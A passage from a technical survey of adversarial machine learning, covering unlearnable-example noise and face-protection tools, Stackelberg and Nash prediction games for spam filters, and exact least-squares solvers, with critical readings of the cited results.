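As the share of altered images rises from 80% to 100%, accuracy falls by 67 points with error-minimizing noise and by 69 with TGDA. Accuracy is still high at 80% because the 10,000 images the publisher leaves clean are enough to reach 84.30% on their own (last column). Adding the 40,000 altered images raises accuracy by only one to three points. The network learns very little from the altered images, but they don't stop it from learning from the clean ones. The noise pattern can't help the network fit images that have no noise, so it still has to learn real features for those.

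This makes unlearnable examples a weak attack but a fairly good way to withhold data. Clean versions of the 40,000 images would have raised accuracy by 10.65 points, from 84.30% to 94.95%. With error-minimizing noise, they raised it by only 2.55 points, so the publisher withheld about three quarters of the gain. When injected as poison at ε = 0.03, error-minimizing noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.19 points, compared with 5.54 for TGDA with separate objectives.

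The sharp loss of protection when some images are left unaltered also applies to each class separately. When Huang and colleagues altered every bird image in the training set and no others, the network misclassified almost all birds but did well on the other classes. In a face-recognition test, they altered all the photographs of 50 people in a dataset that also contained 10,525 unprotected people. Accuracy was 16% for the 50 and 86% for the rest. One person can therefore get some protection without everyone else's cooperation, but only by altering all of their own photographs. Even then, a system that compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person worked well on the 50, because it had learned how to compare faces by training on everyone else's photographs.

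TGDA's slightly lower accuracies are not evidence that it is the better method, because Lu and colleagues set no explicit bound on its alterations, whereas error-minimizing noise had to stay within 8/255. Without a bound, a publisher could prevent learning by replacing every photograph with static, but that would leave nothing worth publishing. The error-minimizing column also matches Huang and colleagues' earlier figures exactly, so the two methods may not have been tested under identical training conditions.

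### A publisher moves only once

Huang and colleagues state openly that the publisher cannot modify the data after release. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, turned this assumption into an objection to the whole approach. The publisher has to commit to one alteration, while the learner can keep the photographs and train on them again whenever a better method appears. Let $\mathcal{T}_t$ be the set of training rules available at time $t$. The loss that the publisher can count on is then

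$$V_t(D_p)=\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}_t}\ \mathcal{L}\big(D_v,\,T(D_p)\big).$$

As the set of training rules grows, $V_t$ can fall but not rise. Better noise developed next year will protect only photographs published from then on, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues don't expect an arms race in which publishers catch up. They also say that tools that add this noise give "a false sense of security" and may lead people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

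They tested the objection on two face-protection tools, Fawkes and LowKey. Both failed against a learner who only waited. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a face-recognition model from March 2021, and LowKey failed against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that they had adapted to faces. A learner who didn't want to wait could run the public tools on other people's photographs and train a model to ignore the changes. This training reduced the model's error rate for users of the tools from 55–77% to no higher than its rate for the average person.

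Upgrading to the newer version of Fawkes didn't help users whose old photographs were already online. The newer version caused a 100% error rate on one model if a user had applied it to every photograph, but the rate was 6% if half of the photographs had the older version's protection. A single unprotected photograph could also weaken the protection considerably.

These tools use different noise from unlearnable examples, but the order of moves and the weakness are the same. In adversarial training, the learner trains on the worst small change to each image, which makes faint patterns unreliable. When the learner used this method, Huang and colleagues' noise left accuracy at 79%. Publishers then designed noise with adversarial training in mind. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds the learner's worst-case changes as a third level of the optimization, and Liu and colleagues put adversarial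 training into the learner's objective. Against a learner who allowed changes of 4/255, this lowered accuracy from 76.96% to 52.79%. The new noise works better, but the publisher had to know the learner's training method in advance.

A guarantee that covers unknown methods would be a more direct reply. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, compute an upper bound on clean accuracy that holds with high probability for any model whose parameters lie in a certain region around a stand-in model, however the learner trained it. A later learner with a different architecture or starting point can easily fall outside that region, so the guarantee doesn't remove the objection. Wang and colleagues also took a model that error-minimizing noise had reduced to about 10% accuracy and restored it to nearly 80% by training it further on just 5–10% of the clean images, which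 changed the parameters only slightly.

By 2026 the most common threat to this kind of protection was ordinary practice. Many learners now start from a network that someone else has already trained on a large dataset, and such a network recognizes real content from the start. Li and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and also tried light JPEG compression (quality 90):

| Alteration | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained, with JPEG |
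|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 16.42% | 61.82% | 68.22% |
| Game-based generator | 13.25% | 23.17% | 60.94% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 15.91% |

On clean data, the pretrained network reached 84.10% accuracy. The game-based generator's result of 23.17% did not hold on the larger ResNet-50, where accuracy was 71.42%. BAIT, Li and colleagues' own method, simulates ordinary training of a pretrained network, then adjusts the noise so that the network gives an image of one class the label of another when the second class's noise is added. This trains the noise to override the image's content. In these tests, only very heavy compression, at quality 10, defeated BAIT, raising accuracy to 68.08%.

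BAIT does not help photographs that are already online with older noise. Learners can also freeze some of the pretrained layers instead of retraining the whole network, and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that existing protections then fail, especially when the early layers are frozen. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) finds earlier methods weak against five defenses and proposes a more robust method. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares two authors with the original 2021 paper, concludes that researchers still test most protections mainly against learners who adapt weakly or not at all.

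*Hiding in Plain Sight* extends the same game beyond images to competitors who train copies of a reasoning model on its written reasoning and get no clean text. Its method deletes influential but redundant sentences and limits how detectable the deletions are, since a copier who notices them can filter the text or request it again.

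## Stackelberg prediction games, where the learner moves first

In the poisoning games above, the learner trains after the attacker has moved. The owner of a spam filter usually moves first. The filter is already running, and spammers can send it test messages to see what gets through before they write their next campaign. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) rejected the attacker-first order as a poor fit for this situation and modeled it as a Stackelberg prediction game. The learner leads by committing to a model. The follower, whom they call the data generator, sees the model and then changes the data the model will be applied to.

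Like the game that Dalvi and colleagues studied, this one is about evasion, not poisoning, because the attacker changes the messages after the model is deployed. It becomes relevant to poisoning when the learner retrains on those changed messages.

### The two cost functions

The data generator is a single player who represents everyone who sends email, honest or not. Let $y_i=+1$ for spam and $y_i=-1$ for legitimate mail. The filter turns a message $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features, and computes the score $f_w(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$. It blocks the message if the score is positive. If $\dot x_i$ is the altered version of the old message $x_i$, and $\dot D$ is the whole altered sample, the costs of the learner (L) and the data generator (G) are

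$$J_L(w,\dot D)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(f_w(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

$$J_G(w,\dot D)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{G,i}\,\ell_G\big(f_w(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_G}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\phi(\dot x_i)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

Each player has its own loss function $\ell$ and its own weights $c$, which sum to 1. A provider can use the weights to count a blocked invoice as a worse error than a delivered advertisement. The last term in the learner's cost function penalizes large parameters, and the last term in the data generator's penalizes changes to the data.

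The learner has only old mail, so it works out how senders would have changed that mail in reaction to its model and uses the result, the altered sample $\dot D$, as a stand-in for future mail. This sample looks like a poisoned training set, but nobody ever sends the messages in it. Brückner and Scheffer warn against mistaking it for test data, which senders produce only after both players have committed.

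Let $R(w)$ be the set of the data generator's best responses to $w$, meaning the altered samples that minimize $J_G$. The learner's equilibrium choice is

$$w^*\in\arg\min_w\ \max_{\dot D\in R(w)}\ J_L(w,\dot D).$$

This is a pessimistic equilibrium, but the learner is now the pessimist because it leads. The game is still not zero-sum, because the two players' cost functions need not be opposites. In Brückner and Scheffer's example, a fraudster's goal of profiting from stolen account details is not simply the reverse of an email provider's goal of catching spam without blocking real mail.

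### How far each message moves

Brückner and Scheffer's Theorem 1 turns this bilevel problem into an ordinary constrained one. For a fixed $w$, the data generator can treat each message separately. Write $z_i=\phi(\dot x_i)$ for the altered features. At the data generator's minimum, the gradient with respect to $z_i$ is zero:

$$c_{G,i}\,\ell_G'(w^\top z_i,\,y_i)\,w+\frac{\rho_G}{n}\big(z_i-\phi(x_i)\big)=0.$$

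The first term is a multiple of $w$, so the change $z_i-\phi(x_i)$ must be one too. Every message therefore moves along the weight vector, $z_i=\phi(x_i)+\tau_i w$, and its score becomes $f_w(x_i)+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2$. Substituting this into the gradient condition leaves one equation for one number:

$$\tau_i=-\frac{n\,c_{G,i}}{\rho_G}\;\ell_G'\big(f_w(x_i)+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\;y_i\big).$$

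There is a simple geometric reason for this. Movement at right angles to $w$ costs the data generator something and leaves the score unchanged, so a rational data generator avoids it. The learner can now solve a single problem:

$$\min_{w,\,\tau}\ \sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(f_w(x_i)+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to the equation for each }\tau_i.$$

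The theorem rests on three assumptions about the data generator:

- its loss is convex and continuously differentiable in the score;
- its price of change is the squared distance in feature space;
- it can move a message to any point in feature space.

Together, the first two make the best response unique in feature space. Several messages may share the same features, but they all give the learner the same loss. The maximum over $R(w)$ is therefore unnecessary, and the pessimistic assumption has no effect in the case the theorem covers.

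The third assumption doesn't hold for real email. The filters in Brückner and Scheffer's experiments classify a message by which words it contains. Each word is either present or absent, but the theorem also allows fractional values, which spammers can't produce.

The single problem is still not convex, so a standard solver may find only a local solution. (When both players use squared loss, an exact solution is possible, as the next section explains.)

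An invented example shows what the learner gains by anticipating the data generator's reaction. Let $\lVert w\rVert^2=4$ and $\rho_G=2$, give all messages equal weight, and let the data generator's loss for a message with score $s$ be $\log(1+e^s)$. A spam message that starts with a score of 3 moves until its score is 1.40. A legitimate message with a score of −3 moves only to −3.09, because the filter already accepts it. If the learner doubles all its weights to catch the spam by a wider margin, the spam's original score rises to 6, but its score after the spammer reacts falls to 0.68. With larger weights, each unit of change lowers the score more, so the spammer changes the message more.

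In the earlier game between a spammer and a filter owner, the learner gained nothing by moving first, because the spammer attacked no matter what the learner did. Here the extent of the spammer's attack depends on the learner's choice.

### Three versions of the data generator

Brückner and Scheffer work out the game for three loss functions, two of which lead back to older classifiers.

In the worst-case version, the data generator's loss is the negative of the learner's, $\ell_G=-\ell_L$, with the same weights. The two losses can't both be convex unless they are linear, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. The problem still simplifies, because the data generator moves each message separately, within a limited distance, to where it most increases the learner's loss. If the learner uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,s)$, the game becomes the support vector machine (SVM) for invariances, a 2007 method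 that trains on the worst permitted version of each example.

The linear version sets $\ell_G=s$, so every sender wants a lower score, however low it already is. The derivative is always 1, so $\tau_i=-n\,c_{G,i}/\rho_G$. With equal weights, every score falls by the same amount, $\kappa=\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_G$. A learner with hinge loss then requires a score of at least $1+\kappa$ from spam and at most $-(1-\kappa)$ from legitimate mail. With $\lVert w\rVert^2=4$ and $\rho_G=8$, these thresholds are 1.5 and −0.5. The result is the SVM with uneven margins, which becomes the ordinary SVM as the penalty for change, $\rho_G$, goes to infinity.

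The logistic version uses $\ell_G=\log(1+e^s)$, as in the example above. The loss is close to zero for a message that passes easily, so its sender has little reason to change it. Brückner and Scheffer checked this by counting words. At $\rho_G=4$, the data generator added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and removed 17.6, but added 1.4 to each legitimate message and removed 1.6. At $\rho_G=1024$, it changed fewer than two words per spam message and practically none in legitimate mail. The loss is the same function for spam and legitimate mail, so the difference arises because the filter already gives most legitimate mail a low score.

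### The spam study

Brückner and Scheffer tested the three versions on four collections of email:

- 169,612 messages from an email provider, from 2007 to 2010;
- 128,117 from mailing lists and a spam trap, from 1999 to 2006;
- 108,178 of the authors' own messages and newsletters, from 2005 to 2010;
- 75,496 from TREC 2007, a public test collection that covers about three months.

For each collection, they trained every method on 200 spam and 200 non-spam messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest, and repeated this 20 times with new draws. They split the later messages into 20 consecutive periods and measured performance in each with the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks.

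This gives 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. The table shows how often the method at the top did significantly better and significantly worse than the one on the left. "Nash" is logistic regression trained for a simultaneous version of the game.

| Compared with | Worst-case | Linear | Logistic | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 50–8 | 54–6 | 69–6 | 72–0 |
| Logistic regression | 29–0 | 48–6 | 57–5 | 72–0 |
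| SVM for invariances | 10–39 | 23–20 | 30–18 | 40–6 |
| Nash | 2–57 | 17–33 | 16–14 | – |

Brückner and Scheffer's main result is that the logistic version had more wins than losses against every other method, but its lead over the Nash model was tiny. The two differed significantly in only 30 of 80 comparisons, and the Nash model had a better record than the logistic version against both ordinary classifiers. The study gives good evidence for preparing a filter for change, but almost no reason to prefer the leader's solution to the simultaneous one.

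In theory, the learner should benefit from moving first. If the data generator always has exactly one best response, the learner can commit to its Nash action and get the Nash result, so its best commitment is at least as good. But the test could hardly show such an advantage, because the spammers had never seen the filters. The test measures how well each filter handles several years of change in spam, whatever the cause. On TREC 2007, where there was little time for change, most methods performed about equally well. The 80 comparisons are also not independent, since the same 20 trained filters appear in all the periods of a collection.

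On the provider's mail, the game models' advantage over the ordinary classifiers shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 messages, while the difference in running time grew. The linear version was the fastest of the game models.

### When both players move at once

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) introduced the Nash model. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, here a filter paired with an altered sample.

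Brückner and Scheffer point out that a learner can rely on a Nash equilibrium only if the data generator also plays its part in that equilibrium, the generator knows nothing about the chosen model, and no other equilibrium exists. If there are two equilibria and each player picks a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly. The Stackelberg solution requires only that the data generator respond rationally and that the learner know the generator's costs.

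The 2009 paper gave conditions for a single equilibrium, but the proof was wrong. It assumed that the sum of two matrices had a stability property because each of them had it separately. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, report that Kanzow found the error, and they prove a replacement. At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and twice differentiable, the penalty terms are strongly convex, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. For the equilibrium to be unique, three more conditions are sufficient:

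- the players' losses have the same second derivative at every score;
- the product $\rho_L\rho_G$ is large enough;
- the players give each message the same weight, or the price of changing a message doesn't depend on changes to the others.

The first condition is the most restrictive, but it holds when both players use logistic loss. With equal weights, the second condition then becomes $\rho_L\rho_G\ge 1$. If spammers face only a small penalty for change, say $\rho_G=0.1$, the learner needs a penalty of at least $\rho_L=10$ on its own parameters. Even when the product was a quarter of the bound, the paper's algorithms found the same equilibrium from every starting point. At much lower values, some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria.

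Preparing for an adversary lowers performance if none appears. In a test on the provider's mail, ordinary logistic regression had an F-measure of 0.957 on unaltered messages, and the Nash version had 0.924. After the data generator made its equilibrium changes, the figures were 0.912 and 0.925. The Nash version therefore scored 0.033 lower without an adversary and 0.013 higher with one. The tradeoff was much better on the mailing-list collection, where it scored 0.003 lower without an adversary and 0.018 higher with one.

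A more basic difficulty is that the learner has to know $\rho_G$, which sets how heavily the data generator is penalized for changing the data. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from mail newer than the training data but older than the test data. They ended up setting it by hand because its value barely affected performance on that mail, although it did matter on the test data. The same problem affects the Stackelberg game, where the learner's whole advantage comes from correctly predicting the data generator's reaction.

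They suggest choosing between the two games according to what the data generator knows about the model. The Stackelberg version suits a data generator with full information. They call this assumption a pessimistic approximation of reality, because email providers and card companies don't publish their security measures in full. If the learner keeps retraining on new data, they recommend modeling the interaction as a simultaneous game played repeatedly.

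### Data generators with more than one best response

Theorem 1 needs a convex loss and gives the data generator only one best response in feature space. Benfield and colleagues dropped both restrictions in their 2024 model. The learner trains on the old data as they are, plus a batch of artificial messages that the data generator designs to get past the filter:

$$F(w,\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L(w,x_i,y_i)+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathcal L\big(w,\,G(z_k,\theta),\,\gamma_k\big).$$

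$G(z_k,\theta)$ is an artificial message and $\gamma_k$ is its true label. The formula resembles the training loss in an injection attack, but the learner adds the hostile messages itself to train against them.

The data generator controls how often each word appears. For every word in every message, the learner first draws a random number $v$ between 0 and 1. The word's value in that message is then

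$$t(v,\alpha,\beta)=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(\alpha(v-\beta))+1\big).$$

If $\alpha$ is large, the value is close to 0 when $v$ is below $\beta$ and close to 1 when $v$ is above it. The share of artificial messages that lack the word is therefore roughly $\beta$. This keeps word values nearly binary while giving the data generator continuous quantities to adjust, and it imposes no penalty for changing the data. The data generator's loss is the learner's loss with the labels swapped.

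Without convexity, the substitution behind Theorem 1 does not work. Benfield and colleagues instead write down conditions that a local solution must satisfy, mainly that certain gradients are zero, and solve them with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, a standard algorithm for systems of equations. These conditions are not sufficient because, like the stationarity condition behind the total gradient, they can also hold where the data generator's response is not a minimum.

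Benfield and colleagues prove that the data generator can have several best responses, but they don't show that the choice among them affects the learner's cost. Their proof uses a single artificial message and two settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that produce exactly the same message, so the learner's cost is the same for both. In that case, a pessimistic learner and an optimistic one would choose the same filter. With many messages, the generator may well have best responses that differ in their cost to the learner, but the experiments don't include an optimistic version of the model, so any improvement could come from features other than pessimism.

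They tested the new model on spam from 1993 to 2007 and on more than three million genuine and fake Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2014, training on the oldest 2,000 items in each case and testing on later years. On the email, the new model did no better than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001 and was often worse. From 2003 on, it beat the 2011 Stackelberg model every year for at least one size of the artificial batch. On the reviews, the 2011 model was better from 2004 to 2006, the new model matched or beat it from 2007 for at least one batch size, and from 2012 to 2014 the new model won with every batch size. The 2012 to 2014 result is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on picking the best batch size, which a learner couldn't have known in advance. Small batches, of 5% or 7.5% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set, generally worked best.

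The results also depended heavily on where the algorithm started, and the most reliable starting points resembled real training messages. A likely reason is that $\alpha$ started at 1,000, which makes the curve so steep that a small change in $\beta$ rarely alters any message. The gradients are then almost zero, so the data generator tends to stay near its starting point.

*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the data generator's unlimited freedom and gives an example with a message that says an account has been compromised. A reworded version that kept the meaning gave the data generator a loss of 0.869, while a string of random letters gave it 0.443. An unrestricted data generator would therefore prefer the random letters, which no spammer would send.

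Their new model starts from real messages and requires each altered message $X_i$ to stay similar to its original $X_i^0$:

$$\frac{X_i\cdot X_i^0}{\lVert X_i\rVert\,\lVert X_i^0\rVert}\ \ge\ \delta.$$

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.992 for the rewording and 0.735 for the random letters, so a threshold of 0.9 would allow only the rewording. But cosine similarity does not depend on length. If any permitted direction gives a negative score, the data generator can make the score arbitrarily negative by lengthening the vector, so it has no best response. The ties that the paper proves exist are again harmless to the learner, because the tied messages have the same score.

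In the experiments, the best restricted classifier for each year beat ordinary logistic regression in every test period, and it beat the 2011 model in all but one year of the email data. Its lead over the unrestricted model was smaller. The clearer gain was in consistency across 100 random starts, in a test where the data generator could alter only two messages and $\delta=0.999$ limited changes of direction to less than 3 degrees. In the paper's measurements, tighter limits kept the filter closer to ordinary logistic regression, so part of the consistency may come from the game having less influence on training.

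Others have since trained the 2011 model with faster algorithms. Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, trained it on one spam collection and tested it on that collection and three others. After training on TREC 2007 with cross-entropy loss, an ordinary classifier averaged 57.6% accuracy over the four collections, while the game model averaged 76.9% with an older solver and 75.7% with theirs. Their solver did much better than the older one after training on the LingSpam collection with hinge loss, averaging 75.0% against 64.6%. The ordinary classifier averaged 57.1% there.

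These gains are large, but they were measured on different collections of email, not on spam written in response to the filter. The ordinary classifier trained on TREC 2007 caught almost no spam in one of the other collections, so lowering its blocking threshold alone might have recovered part of the difference. The convergence theory of Cao and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either, because it requires the learner's cost to be strongly concave in the altered data, whereas hinge loss and cross-entropy are convex in the data when the classifier is linear.

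## Exact solutions when both sides use squared loss

Solvers for Stackelberg prediction games, where the learner commits to a model first, usually guarantee only a local solution. But in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh (2020) found that the learner can find the best possible linear model when both players measure error by squared distance. Later methods do so for datasets with tens of thousands of features.

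The data providers in this game are less hostile than spammers. Each example has features $x$, a true label $y$ that the learner wants to predict, and a label $z$ that the provider would like the learner to predict. For an insurance company, $y$ might be a customer's actual medical costs and $z$ a lower figure that would lead to a cheaper quote. The provider sees the learner's weights $w$ and replaces $x$ with the $\hat x$ that minimizes

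$$(w^\top\hat x-z)^2+\gamma\,\lVert\hat x-x\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the price of changing the data.

### The provider's reply

Let $s=w^\top\hat x$ be the prediction after the change. As in the general game, setting the provider's gradient to zero shows that the point moves along the weight vector:

$$\hat x=x+\frac{z-s}{\gamma}\,w.$$

Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ and solving for $s$ gives

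$$s=\frac{w^\top x+\alpha z}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

The prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction, $w^\top x$, and the provider's target, $z$. Larger model weights move it toward $z$, and a higher penalty for changing the data moves it back toward the honest prediction.

The learner can now leave the provider out of the problem and minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\left(\frac{w^\top x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha}-y_i\right)^2$$

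over $w$ alone. This is still hard, because $\alpha$ depends on $w$ and appears in the denominator, so the function is not convex.

### An example with one data point

For a single point with $x=2$, $y=1$, $z=0$ and $\gamma=1$, the prediction after manipulation is $2w/(1+w^2)$. A learner who ignores the provider picks $w=0.5$, which fits the honest data exactly. The provider then lowers $x$ to 1.6, and the model predicts 0.8. A learner who anticipates the manipulation picks $w=1$, so the provider lowers $x$ to 1 and the model correctly predicts 1.

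The second learner's accuracy depends on the provider making the manipulation it expects. If the provider left $x$ at 2, this learner would predict 2. A wrong guess about $\gamma$ can also make its predictions less accurate. If the true $\gamma$ were 4, the learner with $w=1$ would predict 1.6, while the naive learner would predict 0.94.

Anticipation doesn't always remove the error either. With $\gamma=1$, the prediction can't exceed 1, so if the true label were 1.2, the best weight would still be 1 and the error would be 0.2.

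The example also shows why an ordinary solver can fail. With the original label, $y=1$, the squared error is highest at $w=-1$, where it is 4. A gradient method that starts at $w=-2$ moves away from that peak, toward more negative weights. The squared error approaches 1, and the method never reaches $w=1$, where the error is zero.

### From thirty convex problems to one

Bishop and colleagues write the learner's total error as a ratio $N/D$, with $D=(1+\alpha)^2$, and search for its lowest value by bisection. For a guess $q$, they minimize $N-qD$. If the minimum is negative, some weights achieve a ratio below $q$, so $q$ is too high. Otherwise, the lowest ratio is at least $q$. Each test halves the remaining interval.

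Each test is a nonconvex problem with only one constraint, which links $\alpha$ to $w$. A theorem called the S-lemma converts such a problem into a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a certain matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard software can solve this program.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, found that bisection needed about 30 of these semidefinite programs per dataset. They reduced this to one by making $q$ an unknown and finding the largest $q$ for which $N-qD$ is never negative. They then changed coordinates to make the matrix almost diagonal. This splits the condition on the whole matrix into simple conditions on individual numbers, which form a second-order cone program. Each step of the solver then takes time proportional to the number of features, $n$, instead of $n^3$, but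 finding the new coordinates requires an eigendecomposition.

Their times on artificial data, in seconds, were:

| Examples × features | Bisection | One semidefinite program | Cone program | Eigendecomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1,000 | 956 | 69 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 × 2,000 | 7,496 | 178 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 3,000 × 6,000 | – | 8,769 | 2.62 | 10.44 |

Wang and colleagues report a speedup of more than 20,000 times, which comes from the middle row and excludes the eigendecomposition time. Including that time, the speedup is about 9,700 times. On real data, 52,397 blog posts with 281 features each, they report that the cone program is about 1,000 times as fast as bisection.

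### Least squares on a sphere

The eigendecomposition was now the bottleneck for large problems. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed it with a change of variables:

$$\tilde w=\frac{2}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)}\,w,\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

The new variables always satisfy $\lVert\tilde w\rVert^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$, so they lie on a sphere of radius 1. The denominator disappears, and the learner's problem becomes

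$$\min\ \left\lVert\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}X\tilde w+\frac{\tilde\alpha}{2}z-\Big(y-\frac z2\Big)\right\rVert^2\quad\text{on the sphere,}$$

where the rows of $X$ are the examples and $y$ and $z$ now list all the labels. This is ordinary least squares apart from the restriction to the sphere.

In the one-point example, the sphere is a circle and the squared error is $(\tilde w-1)^2$. The weight $w=-2$ becomes the point $(-0.8,\,0.6)$. Moving downhill from this point leads over the top of the circle, $(0,1)$, and down to $(1,0)$, which is the solution $w=1$. The top of the circle corresponds to infinitely large weights, so in the original variable the path goes to minus infinity and comes back from plus infinity. No ordinary gradient method could follow that path.

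Wang and colleagues solve the new problem with a Krylov method, which builds the solution by repeatedly multiplying the data matrix by vectors. Zeros in the matrix add no computation to these products, so the method is especially fast on sparse data, where most features of each example are zero. On real datasets, its objective values matched those of the cone program almost exactly.

We can also check whether a solution on the sphere is the best one. The objective equals $r^\top Hr+2g^\top r$ plus a constant, where $r=(\tilde w,\tilde\alpha)$. A point $r$ on the sphere is globally optimal if some number $\lambda$ satisfies $(H+\lambda I)r=-g$ and $H+\lambda I$ has no negative eigenvalues. The first condition alone guarantees only that the point is stationary. In the example, the worst weight, $w=-1$, meets the first condition with $\lambda=-2$ but fails the second.

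### The alternating method of 2026

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, keep the spherical constraint but use a different solver. They maintain two copies of the solution, one that lowers the squared error and one that stays on the sphere. Each round updates the first copy by solving a linear system, moves the second to the nearest suitable point on the sphere, and adjusts a correction term that pulls the copies together. The matrix in the linear system never changes, so the method factorizes it once and reuses the factors, and every later round takes little computation.

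The table compares the solvers on artificial data with 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and $\gamma=0.1$. Times are in seconds, and the two papers used different computers.

| Nonzero entries | Cone program, 2022 | Krylov, 2022 | Cone program, 2026 | Krylov, 2026 | Alternating, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,539 | 2.42 | 516 | 6.48 | 62.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,082 | 0.24 | 467 | 1.05 | 26.2 |
| 0.01% | 991 | 0.04 | 342 | 1.35 | 0.68 |

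The alternating method beat the Krylov method only on the sparsest data, where each example has about three nonzero features. Even on such data, the Krylov method did better when the dataset was very large and had many more examples than features.

The new method may not be faster than the Krylov method. At 0.01%, the Krylov method took 36 times as long in the 2026 tests as in 2022, although the cone program ran almost three times faster on the newer machine. The software or its settings probably slowed the Krylov method down. If the 2022 time is the fair one to use, the Krylov method is about 18 times faster than the new method.

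The proof of the "global optimality" in the title also has a gap. Wei and colleagues prove that their method approaches stationary points and infer that these are globally optimal, but the second condition in the test above doesn't follow from the first. In the one-point example, the method converges to the worst weight if it starts exactly there with no correction and a penalty parameter of 10. It escapes if the start is slightly different, so the gap matters more for the proof than in practice. On three real datasets, the method's objective values were within 0.01% of the cone program's.

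### Where the accuracy comes from

All these solvers aim to find the same model, so its value depends on how well it predicts. Bishop and colleagues tested it on the medical costs of 1,338 people, each of whom wanted a prediction $100 below their true cost. When $\gamma$ was above 0.4, the model's predictions were on average at least $45 more accurate than those of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. When people wanted a $300 reduction and $\gamma$ was above 0.5, the advantage was at least $120. They also tested the model on 1,599 red wines whose producers wanted a rating of at least 8 out of 10, and the advantage was more than one rating point when $\gamma$ was above 0.1.

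The errors on the insurance data are suspiciously small. Bills ranged from $1,000 to $63,000, yet in the $100 test every method's typical error was below about $135. Facts such as age, body mass index and smoking status could hardly predict medical costs that well.

This can happen because, under the formula for $s$, every prediction approaches $z$ as the weights grow, and in this test $z$ is exactly $100 below the true cost. A learner with huge weights would therefore be about $100 off for every customer, even if the features were useless. The customers supply the information, because the model assumes that they know their true costs and adjust their answers to get a quote $100 below them. Customers who just want the cheapest quote would not give the learner this information, so the dollar figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a real insurer.

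### What the exact solution assumes

The learner must know $\gamma$ and have a training set that lists each provider's $z$. Bishop and colleagues concede that a learner often can't know providers' aims in advance. Li and Liu, in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation* (2024), prove that the learned weights approach the true ones as the dataset grows, but they assume that the data come from this game, with normally distributed features and known aims. Their theorem supports the solver but doesn't show that real providers behave this way.

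Every provider also faces the same $\gamma$ and can move its point any distance if it accepts the penalty. The shared $\gamma$ gives every term in the learner's problem the same denominator. The exact methods depend on this, so they can't handle a mixture of people who manipulate their data and people who never do. Setting $z=y$ doesn't stop a provider from manipulating its data. In the wine test, producers who were happy with their true rating still altered their measurements to make the prediction more accurate. Unlike an injection attack, the game also has no poisoning budget.

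The exact solutions are hard to extend beyond linear models. Bishop and colleagues sketch a version for nonlinear features, but it guarantees only the best model within a limited family. In the NeurIPS 2020 reviews of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, one reviewer called the setting natural but narrow, and another doubted that the analysis would extend directly beyond linear regression.

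### When altered data reach the training set

Bishop and colleagues state that the training data are verified and unaltered, and that providers change only the data the finished model receives. Wei and colleagues instead describe a provider who alters training data after seeing the model. Those changes can affect only a later model, so this version of the game needs repeated retraining.

The exact solvers find the best single commitment, but repeated retraining can move the learner away from it. In the one-point example with a true label of 1.2, the best commitment is $w=1$, which gives a prediction of 1. A learner that retrains starts with the naive weight, 0.6, and after each round fits the data the provider has just altered. The provider always starts again from $x=2$. The prediction rises from 0.88 to 1.00 after two rounds of retraining, then falls to 0.12 after eight, when the weight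 has reached 16. Each new model fits the previous round's data perfectly, but its larger weight makes the next manipulation more effective.

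## Equilibria when the learner expects poisoning

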